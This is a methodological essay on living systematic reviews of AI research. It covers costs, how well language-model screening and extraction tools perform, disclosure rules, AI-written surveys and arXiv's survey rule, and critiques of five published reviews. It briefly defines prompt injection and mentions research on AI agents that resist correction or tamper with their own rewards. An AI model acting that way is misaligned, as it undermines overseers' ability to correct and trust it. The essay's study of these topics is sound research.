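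Gavin Leech and colleagues have published the *Shallow review of technical AI safety* every year since 2023. They said they spent only about an hour on each entry in the 2024 edition and were not specialists in most of the topics. An hour per entry is reasonable for mapping who is doing what, but far too little for judging whether the methods work.

### What a month of updating costs

The workload of a living review depends mainly on how many papers the search returns. In *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews*, Millard, Synnot and colleagues (2019) followed six early projects, whose teams screened between three and 300 records a month. The review authors' work ranged from five minutes to 32 hours a month.

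Two invented machine learning reviews differ in scope. The narrow one is about whether a certain type of defence protects AI agents from prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. The broad one is about which methods make AI agents safer. In this example, the narrow search returns 150 new records a month and the broad one returns 3,000. In both reviews, the reviewers read the full text of a tenth of the records and find that a fifth of those are eligible.

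Two people do each step independently. Each spends one minute on an abstract, ten minutes on a full text, and two and a half hours extracting data from an eligible study and appraising it. Searching, record-keeping, meetings and a short monthly notice take another ten hours in total. These times are guesses, and ten hours is probably too low for the larger team.

| Task | Narrow question (hours) | Broad question (hours) |
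|---|---|---|
| Screen abstracts | 5 | 100 |
| Read full texts | 5 | 100 |
| Extract and appraise eligible studies | 15 (3 studies) | 300 (60 studies) |
| Search, records, meetings and notice | 10 | 10 |
| **Total per month** | **35** | **510** |

If a full-time job is 150 hours a month, the narrow review needs about a quarter of one person's time, and the broad one needs 3.4 full-time people. Even software that screened every abstract perfectly would save the broad team only a fifth of its hours, because extraction and appraisal take much longer than screening.

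Heron and colleagues' experience suggests that the broad review is unrealistic for volunteers. Their core team of seven became overwhelmed as its searches grew and recruited 20 volunteers, who each agreed to work at least three hours a month. The largest search returned 4,213 records, which had built up over almost eight months at about 540 a month. The broad machine learning review would have more than five times as many each month.

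The workload would also grow. If the number of papers rises by 47% a year, as it recently did in arXiv's artificial intelligence category, the broad review would need about 1,090 hours a month after two years, or more than seven full-time staff. The narrow one would need 64 hours, still less than half of one full-time job.

### When living mode is worth its cost

The benefit of a living review is that people spend less time acting on an outdated answer. Living mode is worth its cost if

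*p* × *m* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the number of times a year that new evidence changes the conclusion, *m* is how many months sooner readers learn of each change, *L* is the monthly loss from acting on the old conclusion, and *C* is the yearly cost of keeping the review in living mode.

Suppose each review also publishes two full updates a year, each taking 80 hours, and staff time costs $60 an hour. The narrow review then costs about $35,000 a year, and the broad one about $377,000. If the conclusion changes once every two years, and readers learn of the change a year earlier with living mode, *p* × *m* is 0.5 × 12, or 6. The narrow review pays for itself if acting on the old conclusion costs more than about $5,800 a month, and the broad review does if it costs more than about $63,000 a month.

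This calculation somewhat overstates the extra work of living mode, because a team that updated the review later would still have to screen and appraise the same papers. It may also overestimate how often conclusions change. The medical estimate of 23% within two years implies a *p* of only about 0.12, which would make both thresholds four times as high. Nobody has measured *p* for machine learning reviews, but it is probably high for rankings of models and lower for questions about how people learn or work with AI.

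The formula shows why a narrow question, a real decision and paid staff all matter. A narrow question keeps *C* low. If no decision depends on the answer, *L* is close to zero and a living review isn't worth maintaining even if *C* is low. For a company choosing a defence for millions of users, *L* could be very large. Without paid staff, the team is likely to stop updating the review, so *m* falls to zero while readers continue to trust it because it is still labelled as living.

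*Methods and guidance on conducting, reporting, publishing, and appraising living systematic reviews* identifies important topics with substantial uncertainty and frequent new publications as the best candidates for living reviews. In machine learning, frequent publication raises *p*, but it also raises *C*, and many of the new papers may be too weak to change any conclusion. A team should therefore run its search for a few months before promising a living review, and count the eligible studies as well as the records.

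A living review also can't remove the delays in the original research. A team that searches every month will find new studies quickly, but the models tested in them may already be more than a year old.

For a broad subject, a team could publish a dated map once a year and run living reviews of only one or two narrow questions within it. Each living review needs its own budget and end date. If the money runs out early, the team should publish a retirement notice with the date of the last search, so readers know how old the evidence is.

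## Using AI to carry out reviews

Most of the hours in a living review go into reading papers and extracting data, so a team without enough staff might give some of that work to a language model. Researchers have built systems that attempt every step. For example, AI agents did most of the work for Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 meta-analysis of human-AI teams. But the evidence that such systems work is much stronger for some steps than for others.

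### What the model does at each step

*meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) describes a fairly typical system. Claude, Anthropic's language model, drafts the search strategy, and an expert revises it. To screen a paper, Claude reads the title, abstract and eligibility criteria, answers "include", "exclude" or "uncertain", and gives a short reason. It then fills in an extraction form from the full text and suggests risk-of-bias ratings for a person to review. Ordinary statistical software pools the results, and the draft report takes its numbers directly from that software so that the model can't make them up.

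The system screens every record twice and measures the agreement with Cohen's kappa. Medical reviews use two independent screeners, but here both passes use the same model, so if it misreads a criterion once, it will probably do so again. Lin and Yeh acknowledge that the test measures only how stable the decisions are. They report no accuracy figures for any step.

Measuring accuracy requires answers from people.

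| Step | What the model produces | What evaluators compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Queries, or a ranked list of papers | The studies in a published review |
| Screening | A decision on each record | The original reviewers' decisions |
| Extraction | Numbers in a form | Numbers that people extracted |
| Risk of bias | Answers to signalling questions, and ratings | People's ratings |
| Pooling | Inputs for statistical software | The average in a published meta-analysis |

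These reference answers contain mistakes. If the original reviewers overlooked an eligible study, a system is marked down for finding it. The published review may also be in the model's training data, in which case the model would score higher than it would on a new question.

### Finding papers and choosing among them

*MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested search and selection separately. The researchers took 422 meta-analyses from the Nature Portfolio journals, matched the included studies to PubMed records, and mixed them with similar articles to make a collection of 140,585 articles. For each of 86 meta-analyses held back for testing, a system had to find the included studies and write a report that listed them.

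The best search method, a model trained on other reviews in the set, put 91.7% of the right studies among its top 200 results. GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro then each wrote a report from those 200 titles and abstracts in a single step. The reports listed only 48.4% to 51.2% of the right studies.

The search result overstates how well the system would search PubMed, because the collection it searched is far smaller and was certain to contain the studies. The selection result is more surprising, because GPT-5.4 listed only 48.0% of the right studies even when Xie, Su and colleagues gave it no others. Eight of the 86 reports listed none. A better search would therefore have helped this system little.

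Part of the shortfall may come from how models write reports. Their lists averaged 10 to 13 papers, and a model may mention only the main studies without having judged the others ineligible. But another system in the test had GPT-5.4 explicitly screen the records, and GPT-5.4 approved only 49.0% of the right studies the system's search had found. It worked from titles and abstracts, while some of the original decisions required the full text.

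Reviewers should be wary of evaluations that report only accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct. In the single-step test, GPT-5.4 had an accuracy of 95.1% even though it missed half the studies that belonged in the review. Only about 17 of the 200 papers belonged, so a system that rejected everything would have scored 91.5%.

Other evaluations found much higher sensitivity. Lin and Yeh cite a preprint by Cao and colleagues on otto-SR, a system that reproduced 12 Cochrane reviews with a screening sensitivity of 96.7%. In *MetaRigor*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash screen each record separately, and kept a record at the abstract stage only if both models accepted it. The published percentages imply that their system, also called MetaRigor, passed 46 records to the next stage, including 24 of the 25 relevant ones. With so few relevant records,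 the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 80% to 99%.

Requiring both models to accept a record reduces the reading but raises the risk of losing a relevant paper. By the same calculation, OpenAI's general-purpose agent Codex, also running GPT-5.6 Luna, kept all 25 relevant records but passed 171. *MetaRigor* ranks its own system higher because its measures count precision as well as sensitivity. A review team might reasonably prefer reading 125 more papers to losing one of its 25 studies.

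Estimates of screening sensitivity from these tests range from 49% to 100%, and the differences could come from the models, the instructions or the choice of reviews. None of these estimates is a safe guess for a new review. Combining systems may help. In *MetaSyn*, the final lists from all 12 configurations together contained 75.7% of the right studies, far more than any single list. The combined list would also contain more irrelevant papers for people to remove.

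### Extracting data, rating bias and doing the whole review

An AI system can copy a number correctly from a paper but record the wrong outcome. In one of *MetaRigor*'s tests, an agent called OpenHands was supposed to extract deaths within 90 days from a trial of a stroke treatment. It recorded deaths in hospital instead, which were 42 of 178 treated patients and 44 of 174 others. The correct figures were 68 of 177 and 71 of 171. Checking that the numbers appear in the paper would not catch this mistake. The ratio of the two death rates is about 0.93 either way, so the pooled ratio would hardly change, but the review would badly understate how many patients died.

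MetaRigor recovered 87% of the requested results, and 85% of the results it returned were correct. It did worse at rating risk of bias, matching the human ratings in 71% of individual domains and 62.5% of overall judgements. Some of the mismatches may not be errors, since people also disagree about these ratings. A more serious problem is that MetaRigor identified only 69% of the high-risk cases, and the other three systems identified between 8% and 46%. If a model rates a badly biased study as sound, the review team will leave that study in the analysis meant to exclude such studies.

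Xie, Li and colleagues partly solved this problem by having the model answer the signalling questions and an ordinary program apply the rules that turn the answers into a rating. When the model applied those rules itself, it found only 15% of the high-risk cases.

They also ran seven reviews from extraction to the finished manuscript. The manuscripts contained 72% of the facts in the reference answers, and 83% of the facts they stated were correct. The test started with the right studies already chosen, so these figures don't account for errors in searching or screening.

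Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSYNTHESIS*, tested a complete system on a question about AI: whether messages written by language models are more persuasive than those written by people. The system included five of the seven studies in a human meta-analysis, and missed one of the other two because it could not get the PDF. It also added three studies. One was too recent for the human review, one was a preprint from a site that the human team had not searched, and one was included by mistake, since it measured which messages people preferred instead of whether they were persuaded.

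The average effect was *g* = 0.143 in the automated review (95% confidence interval 0.059 to 0.226) and 0.020 in the human one. Taherinezhad and colleagues call these broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance taken from earlier work on reanalysis. That tolerance is too wide for this question, because the automated result suggests that language models are somewhat more persuasive than people, while the human result suggests little or no difference. The new studies might justify a different answer, but the comparison can't show which answer is right.

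### Whether medical results carry over to arXiv

Nearly all this evidence comes from medicine and related fields. Machine learning has no standard subject headings, but that may matter less for these systems than for a keyword search, because the best search model in *MetaSyn* compared the meaning of texts and didn't use headings.

Abstracts are a bigger problem. Many medical journals require an abstract to state the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome under separate headings. A machine learning abstract may report a "state-of-the-art" result without naming the baseline, the model version or the benchmark. One of the two hardest reviews in *MetaSyn* had a similar difficulty. It covered women's role in delivering water and sanitation programmes, a role that titles seldom mention, and the top 100 results from the best search method included fewer than 30% of the review's studies.

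Machine learning also has an advantage, because anyone can download the full text of an arXiv paper, while only 57% of the articles in *MetaSyn* had full text in PubMed's free archive. When an abstract doesn't show whether a paper meets a criterion, a team could have a model screen the full text. This would take more computing but avoid many guesses.

Data extraction will probably be harder than in medicine. A trial may report one main outcome for two groups, while a machine learning paper may have a table of 12 methods, eight benchmarks and three models. Such a table has 288 numbers, most of which could be mistaken for the ones the review needs. Rating the risk of bias will be harder too, because machine learning has no established tool whose rules a program could apply.

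*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) used a model to screen machine learning papers for studies of how well safety training works in languages with little training data, such as Hausa and Yoruba. The team searched arXiv, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and found about 1,500 papers, or 1,300 without duplicates. A keyword program reduced these to 242. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged each title and abstract against the team's criteria and kept 70, and the team retained 50 of those.

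The team checked the 172 papers Claude excluded and found that none was useful. If the check was sound, Claude lost no useful papers at this step, which is encouraging. But keeping 50 of 50 relevant papers is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as about 94%. Lemofouet and colleagues don't report who did the check, or whether that person read the full papers or knew Claude's decisions. Someone who knows that a paper has been rejected may look at it less carefully.

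The check also doesn't cover the roughly 1,060 papers that the keyword program removed before Claude saw them. If 2% of those were relevant, the review missed 21 relevant papers, and the two steps together kept only about 70% of the relevant ones (50/71). The keyword program may have lost more relevant papers than the language model did. The team could have had Claude read all 1,300 abstracts, or checked a random sample of the papers the program discarded.

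The models in these tests were not the strongest available by December 2026, and Lin and Yeh designed their system around the much older Claude Opus 4 and Haiku 3.5. Newer models would probably make fewer extraction mistakes. The choice of model can also greatly affect screening. In *MetaRigor*, two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 193 records, while two copies of GPT-5.6 Luna passed 52. But no model can find a baseline in an abstract that doesn't mention one. In *MetaSyn*, all three models missed about half the studies when they worked in the same way.

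A team can test its chosen model by having two people screen a sample of the team's records without seeing the model's decisions. The sample needs enough relevant papers to be informative. If it contains only ten and the model finds them all, the model's true sensitivity could still be as low as 74%.

### Disclosure and responsibility

Cochrane and three other organisations that produce evidence reviews have agreed on a common policy. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) allows review authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigour. They remain responsible for everything in the review, and a person must oversee the AI.

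Authors have to declare any use of AI that makes or suggests a judgement, including screening, extraction, bias ratings and text that sums up the strength of the evidence. They don't generally have to declare help with spelling or grammar. The declaration covers:

- the tool, its version and the dates of use
- what the tool did, and the evidence that it was suitable for this review
- any financial or other interest the authors have in the tool
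- the tool's known limitations and how they might affect the review

Flemyng and colleagues cite a trial in which a single person screening abstracts missed 13% of the relevant studies, and they suggest that AI could serve as a second screener in rapid reviews. This is one of the safest uses, provided that a paper goes forward when either the person or the model accepts it, because the model can then add papers that the person rejected but can't exclude any that the person accepted.

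The policy is based on RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis), a set of three guidance papers for reviewers, toolmakers and publishers. Thomas and Hair explain in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* that a team should weigh the evidence for a tool, then decide whether to use it as is, with safeguards, or not at all. They distinguish validation from verification. A team that uses AI for screening should validate it by testing its performance in that review. If AI drafts text or translates a search query, a person can verify the output directly.

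RAISE sets no minimum accuracy, because the field hasn't agreed on one. A single threshold might not make sense anyway. Losing 5% of studies at random would barely change an average based on 200 studies, but losing one of four could reverse it.

*PRISMA-LLM* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) proposes more detailed reporting rules, based on 888 papers about automating reviews. Among those published since 2023, 38.0% of the papers on software products reported no evaluation, compared with 9.3% of the papers on language models. Of the language-model papers with a purely positive overall verdict, 52% still mentioned a way the system was not yet reliable enough for its purpose.

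Zabaleta and Lin's framework has a checklist for all reviews that use language models, and five levels of further technical detail. A team that uses a commercial product reports the product's version and settings, while a team that uses several cooperating agents also describes how the agents pass on work and resolve conflicts. The levels measure complexity, not risk. A single prompt that excludes papers without a human check can do more harm than an elaborate system that only edits the prose, so Zabaleta and Lin call for stronger testing wherever an error could change the evidence.

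Lemofouet and colleagues' review would partly satisfy these rules. It gives the exact model and the full prompt, so another team could repeat the screening for as long as the model is available. The more important gap is that it leaves out details of the human check that readers need to judge whether the screening worked.

### The rise in AI-written surveys

Language models also make it easy to write something that looks like a review without doing the work. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, compare the result to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website with so many requests that real visitors can't use it. They collected 10,063 computer science papers posted on arXiv from 2020 to 2024 whose titles contained words such as "survey", "review", "overview" or "taxonomy". The number rose every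 year, and faster from about 2022. (A title search like this also catches some other papers, such as studies of fake product reviews.)

They then ran the papers through a program that estimates how likely a text is to be AI-generated, and the average score rose sharply after 2022. They don't report how often the program is wrong on computer science surveys. The program may also be unable to tell whether a model wrote a survey or only edited one that a person wrote, and editing is a much smaller concern.

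Two other detectors, which Lin, Shan and colleagues used to confirm the trend, give more reason for doubt. From 2020 to 2022, scores rose by 36% on one and 37% on the other. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so it can't explain most of that increase. The detectors may be responding partly to changes in topic or style. Scores rose faster from 2022 to 2024, by 86% and 161% respectively, which fits a real increase in AI writing, but these figures can't show what share of surveys a model wrote.

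The evidence of duplication is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on detecting AI. At least five reviews of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, appeared in about one month. The paper also found that pairs of recent surveys on similar topics shared over 60% of their references, compared with under 40% before 2022. That comparison used only a few papers, and surveys of a new topic will overlap anyway if there is little to cite.

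The paper proposes "Dynamic Live Surveys" as a replacement. An AI agent would watch for new papers and add summaries within hours. Experts would correct the summaries, compare methods and revise the structure. Every change would be recorded, and dated snapshots would give readers a stable version to cite.

One shared survey would be more useful than five overlapping ones. But the proposal relies on experts to keep correcting what the agent adds, and the particle physicists could not maintain even a simple list. The plan also has no fixed protocol or appraisal for bias, so it would produce an up-to-date narrative review rather than a systematic one. The agent would copy new benchmark scores within hours, including faulty ones.

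### arXiv's rule on surveys

In October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that a journal or conference must peer review and accept a computer science survey or position paper before it can be submitted to arXiv. Submissions must include proof of this, and arXiv will probably reject those that don't. The rule does not affect ordinary research papers.

According to 404 Media, arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and described many of them as "little more than annotated bibliographies". arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement of existing policy, since it had always accepted reviews only at its moderators' discretion. It added that other subject categories might do the same if they saw a similar increase in reviews.

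The rule delays good reviews as well as bad ones. The search behind a systematic review is already months old when the review is finished, and waiting for a journal's decision can add months more. The rule suits living reviews especially badly. Peer review of the first version doesn't check later ones, but requiring it for every update would make monthly updates impossible.

*Pre-prints without peer review*, a forum post by root, collects other objections that researchers raised on social media. Some long surveys exceed the page limits of journals and conferences, so their authors may have nowhere to get them reviewed. One researcher thought acceptance at a workshop should be enough. Others suggested a separate category for unreviewed surveys, or a "pending" label that would keep them from counting towards citation statistics.

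In arXiv's defence, its volunteer moderators can check for proof of acceptance much faster than they can judge a survey. A separate category would still need moderators. One commenter welcomed the change because people had been posting "random blog posts using paper templates".

arXiv's rule is reasonable for ordinary surveys, which lose little by waiting, but too blunt for systematic reviews. arXiv could make an exception for reviews with a protocol registered before the search, a complete search log and a list of every screening decision. AI could fabricate these too, but a moderator could rerun one search or check ten decisions in far less time than judging the whole paper would take.

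Until then, a team that wants to publish quickly can use another repository, such as Zenodo or its university's own. The Stanford Digital Repository is already advertised to Stanford authors for this purpose. But this makes reviews harder to find. A team that searches only arXiv for earlier reviews, perhaps to collect known papers for testing its search string, will now miss the newest ones.

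## What existing systematic reviews of AI research achieved

Researchers were publishing systematic reviews of AI long before arXiv restricted them. Five prominent examples show how the method handles different kinds of questions. One maps a whole field to settle an argument about what belongs in it, two examine how researchers work, and two catalogue techniques or models.

### Whether AI safety is a broad field

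In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) used a systematic review to find out which risks researchers address at each stage of an AI system's life and which remedies they propose. They argue that the common association of AI safety with existential risk (the possibility that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future) is too narrow and may put off researchers who work on safety for other reasons.

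The review followed Kitchenham and Charters' guidelines and searched titles, abstracts and keywords in Web of Science and Scopus, chosen because both cover disciplines outside computer science. A paper had to contain a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word related to a stage of the system's life, such as "design", "model", "train" or "delete". The search closed on November 1, 2023.

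The search returned 2,666 unique records. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh added 117 more by tracing citations from 11 influential papers, to catch important work outside the two databases. They excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motivation, or applied only to one narrow domain, which left 383. They read these, added their own keywords, and sorted the papers into eight types of risk.

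The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, for example classifiers that fail when some of their training labels are wrong. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", included papers on agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards, and the few papers that directly discuss existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of ordinary engineering safety and should welcome a wider range of people and motives.

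The ranking of risks partly reflects the search query. "Robust" very often describes a method that tolerates noisy data, so a search for `robust*` will find many papers on noise and outliers regardless of what most safety researchers work on. "Safe" also has technical meanings, and at least two of the included papers are about "safe semi-supervised learning", where "safe" means that adding unlabelled data won't make a classifier less accurate.

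The rule about safety motivation should have removed papers that matched only by accident, but applying it takes judgement, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh don't report how often two people agreed on which papers to remove. A simple test would be to repeat the analysis without the papers that only `robust*` retrieved. If noise and outliers no longer ranked first, the original ranking would be a product of the search terms.

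The query as printed also looks much too broad to return only 2,666 records, since "machine learning", "robust" and "model" occur together in a huge number of abstracts. The methods section mentions no other filter, so anyone who repeated the search would probably get far more results.

The choice of sources skews the results in the same direction as the search terms. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh relied on peer review for baseline quality, which they acknowledge excluded most preprints. They also left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites with long discussions of AI safety, including existential risks from AI. Suppose that 15 of the 383 papers (an invented figure), or 4%, concern undesirable behaviour. Adding 300 preprints and forum posts on that subject would raise its share to 315 out of 683, or 46%. The review therefore can't show how much of AI safety research is about existential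 risk.

Its main conclusion, that the field includes a lot of work on present-day problems, doesn't depend on that share, because finding the work is enough to support it. Without the noise-and-outliers group, papers on adversarial attacks, monitoring, unsafe exploration and several other risks would remain.

The harder objection concerns the definition of AI safety. A proof that a robot arm will stay within its limits could be classed as AI safety or as control engineering, and the choice of search terms determined which before anyone read a paper. A critic who reserves "AI safety" for the dangers of highly capable systems could accept all 383 papers as good research and still reject the conclusion.

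The review's most useful contribution is its coverage of engineering work. A survey by alignment experts would probably have missed much of this work, because it often appears in control and robotics journals that they have little reason to read. The review did not assess the studies for bias, but that matters little for a map of topics, which doesn't rely on the studies' results being right.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also admit that their own keywords introduced some bias, but believe the effect is minimal because they included so many papers. The number of papers doesn't justify that belief, because a large sample reduces random error but doesn't help if the same person misjudges a category in the same way each time. The other limitation is that the search was 15 months old when the paper appeared in February 2025. It had closed less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so it could catch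 very little peer-reviewed work on chatbot safety.

### How researchers work

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the makers of language-model benchmarks ensure construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a benchmark that is supposed to test reasoning may really test arithmetic or the ability to put an answer in the right format.

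One systematic review started with all 46,114 papers in the proceedings of six leading conferences, going back to 2018 for three of them and 2020 for the others. Of these, 2,189 had "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" in the title or abstract. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445.

Starting from complete proceedings avoids the main weakness of the AI safety review. The percentages describe a clearly defined set of papers, and readers know what it excludes. Bean and colleagues point out that the excluded work includes benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and that these benchmarks can be very influential.

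Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity. Critics had complained about many of these faults before. An expert survey could not have established how common each one is, which someone needs to know to decide which to fix first.

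The figures are less exact than their decimal places suggest. In a test on 50 papers, the model's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity) was 84%, so its sensitivity could have been anywhere from 72% to 100%. The experts later kept 85% of the papers the model passed. If its precision in the test was also 85%, its sensitivity was about 83%, and the review missed roughly 90 eligible papers.

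Two reviewers independently coded only 46 of the papers. Their average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52, about the same as in Rezaee's screening test. The results section also reports that 42.6% of benchmarks reuse data from earlier benchmarks, but the recommendations give 38.2% for reuse of earlier benchmarks *or* human exams, a broader category that can't have a smaller share. Neither problem changes the broad findings. Even if the true share of papers with statistical tests were 25% instead of the reported 16%, most would still lack them.

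An older review, *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020), shows what a full appraisal for bias can add. It covered models that used chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. The reviewers registered a protocol in advance, searched arXiv as well as medical databases and preprint servers, and repeated the search several times up to October 3, 2020. Two people independently assessed each paper at every stage.

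Roberts and colleagues screened 2,212 records, of which 319 passed the full-text screening. They then dropped 258 papers that described their methods too poorly for others to reproduce, and used PROBAST to rate the risk of bias in the remaining 61. Fifty-four had a high risk in at least one domain, and the other seven had an unclear risk in at least one. Roberts and colleagues concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use.

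Sixteen of the 61 papers used the same collection of pneumonia X-rays as a comparison group, commonly without mentioning that those patients were between one and five years old. A model could score well on such data by distinguishing children from adults. Roberts and colleagues also found "Frankenstein datasets", which people had assembled from existing datasets and released under a new name. One team reported a test on outside data without realising that the data included both of the datasets it had used for training.

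An expert who read only that paper would see a good score on a test that seemed independent. To find the fault, someone has to trace the images across many papers, which few people would do for an ordinary survey.

The documentation filter limits the conclusion, because the ratings describe only the best-documented fifth of the papers and a poorly described model may still work. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that the filter removed several high-quality papers from leading journals, and they didn't give credit for details that appeared only in a paper's code. The review showed that most of the 319 papers didn't describe the model well enough for readers to tell whether it was any good.

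### Catalogues of techniques and models

*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) surveys how people write prompts for language models. The team searched arXiv, Semantic Scholar and a collection of language-processing papers with 44 keywords, collected 4,247 records and kept 1,565 papers. From these they described 58 techniques for text prompts and defined 33 terms, in a field where authors often used the same word for different things.

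People screened 1,661 papers, and a version of GPT-4 screened the rest. In a test on 100 papers, the model's precision was 89% and its sensitivity 75%. Missing a quarter of the relevant studies could make a meta-analysis of ten trials unreliable, but a catalogue omits a technique only if the model misses every paper about it. If three papers describe a technique and the model misses each one independently, the chance of missing all three is 0.25³, or 1.6%. For a technique that appears in only one paper, the chance is 25%, so the catalogue is probably missing mostly the newest and most obscure ideas.

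Schulhoff and colleagues call this work a meta-analysis, but they did not combine the papers' results statistically. They compared techniques by running several on a standard benchmark themselves. This was sensible for the same reasons that led Blalock and colleagues to rerun pruning methods.

In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) catalogued which language models researchers had applied to programming tasks, and how. They first scanned 4,618 papers from six leading venues, found 51 relevant ones and used these to build a search string for seven databases. Their April 2024 version reports 218,765 records, although the counts it lists for the seven databases add up to 215,765. Several rounds of filtering left 382 papers. Citation tracing produced another 5,152 candidates, of which only 13 qualified.

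Of the final 395 papers, 241 (61%) were arXiv preprints. Hou and colleagues admitted them because the field was so new, and relied on a quality assessment to remove weak ones. They scored each paper on criteria such as clear motivation, description of the techniques and the reputation of the venue, and required 80% of the available points. None of the criteria covered contamination, weak baselines or faulty grading, so a well-written paper with an inflated result could easily pass.

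The scoring also slightly favoured papers from prestigious venues. With whole-number scores, a paper with full marks for its venue needed 14 of the 18 points on the other questions, while a preprint needed 15.

The review's rule on preprints affected its most striking trend. The number of relevant papers rose from 56 in 2022 to 273 in 2023, but Hou and colleagues specifically kept arXiv papers from 2023 and 2024. If they kept no earlier ones, all 241 preprints date from 2023 or January 2024, which leaves only 78 peer-reviewed papers for those 13 months. Interest certainly grew after ChatGPT came out, and many recent preprints were probably still under peer review, but a good part of the fivefold rise may come from the change in what the review counted.

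Another of their findings is more reliable. In 2020, most of the models in these studies were BERT-type models, which analyse text. By 2023, 71% of the uses involved GPT-type models, which generate text. An expert could have described this shift from memory, but would have struggled to date it or estimate its size.

### Citing PRISMA and following the method

Schulhoff and colleagues describe their review as "grounded in the PRISMA process" and include a flow diagram. Roberts and colleagues also cite PRISMA, but they registered a protocol, had two people assess every paper and appraised each included study for bias. The two reviews' flow diagrams don't show these differences because they contain only counts of papers.

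The labels can also be loose. In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) call their study of 60 papers a systematic review in the abstract. In a later table they call it a scoping review, which maps a field without estimating effects. They used PRISMA's extension for scoping reviews, which they present as a way of conducting a review, though it is a reporting checklist. They also prioritized papers from high-impact venues, which is a poor substitute for appraising the papers.

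Some authors are more careful. *PARIS* (Cruz et al., 2026) describes its AI system for writing reviews only as "PRISMA-guided", because "compliance is a property of a report, not of a tool".

Nobody seems to have published an item-by-item audit of how well machine learning reviews follow PRISMA. The closest substitute covers reviews of sentiment analysis, in which software estimates the feelings or opinions in a text. In *Sentiment Analysis in Digital Spaces*, Äyräväinen, Hinds and Davidson (2023) examined 38 reviews, mostly from computer science, which together covered 2,275 studies. They found no tool for judging the quality of computer science reviews, so they made one. Its criteria include whether a review gives the date of its search, checks its screening, assesses the quality of its studies and has a registered protocol.

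Äyräväinen and colleagues judged the reviews' methodological rigour to be limited. The reviews did not even report enough to identify 127 of their studies, including every study in one review. These reviews should have been better than average, because each had to describe a reproducible search to qualify. The result fits Li's finding that very few searches in software engineering reviews can be repeated with similar results. But the sample covers a single topic and only reviews found by January 2023, so we can't tell from it how common these problems are in machine learning now.

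A future audit would need separate scores for how a review was conducted and how it was reported. Hou and colleagues, for example, describe their quality assessment in full and would deserve credit for that under PRISMA, even though the assessment doesn't measure bias.

### Which findings last

The table gives each review's age when its authors posted the version described here.

| Review | Question | End of search | Age when posted | Appraisal of bias |
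|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | What does AI safety research cover? | November 2023 | 15 months | None |
| Bean and colleagues | How valid are language-model benchmarks? | 2024 conferences | About 11 months | Partly, since validity was the subject |
| Roberts and colleagues | Are COVID-19 imaging models fit for use? | October 2020 | 3 months | PROBAST |
| Schulhoff and colleagues | Which prompting techniques exist? | Mainly February 2024 | 4 months | None |
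| Hou and colleagues | Which models do software researchers use, and how? | January 2024 | Under 3 months | General quality score |

A team can finish a large review within a few months of its last search, and Roberts and colleagues did so while still appraising the included studies. But the quickest reviews came out as preprints, and arXiv's rule on computer science surveys would now delay such preprints.

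A review can become outdated quickly even when it is posted soon after its search. Hou and colleagues posted theirs less than three months after their search ended, and wrote that Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude had "not yet found widespread application" in software engineering. By 2026, coding benchmarks routinely tested Claude and Gemini models. The review's list of programming tasks has stayed much more current than its account of which models people used for them. Similarly, the definitions in *The Prompt Report* remain useful even where newer models no longer need the techniques.

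Reviews of how researchers work seem to stay useful longer than reviews of which method performs best. Blalock and colleagues could not name the best pruning method in 2020, but their complaint about inconsistent comparisons still held three years later. Hardly anyone now needs an assessment of the COVID-19 models of 2020, but the warnings about children's X-rays and recycled datasets apply to medical imaging in general. Researchers are also still working on Bean and colleagues' question. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which cites their review, examines 56 benchmarks to see whether tests of the same ability agree and tests of different abilities don't.

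Part of this durability comes from how reviewers word their findings, as in Iacono's example of one model's score on one date. Bean and colleagues' count of papers with statistical tests will stay true, but the claim that "benchmark makers rarely use statistics" will become false if they change their habits, which the review's checklist is meant to achieve. Five reviews are also too few to settle the matter, especially as none of them aimed mainly to rank methods.

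So far, systematic reviews of AI research have worked best for finding faults that recur across many papers and for measuring how common a practice is within a defined set of publications. They have also produced good catalogues, where missing some papers does little harm. They have been less reliable for estimating how much of a loosely defined field each topic accounts for, because the estimate depends heavily on the search terms and databases.

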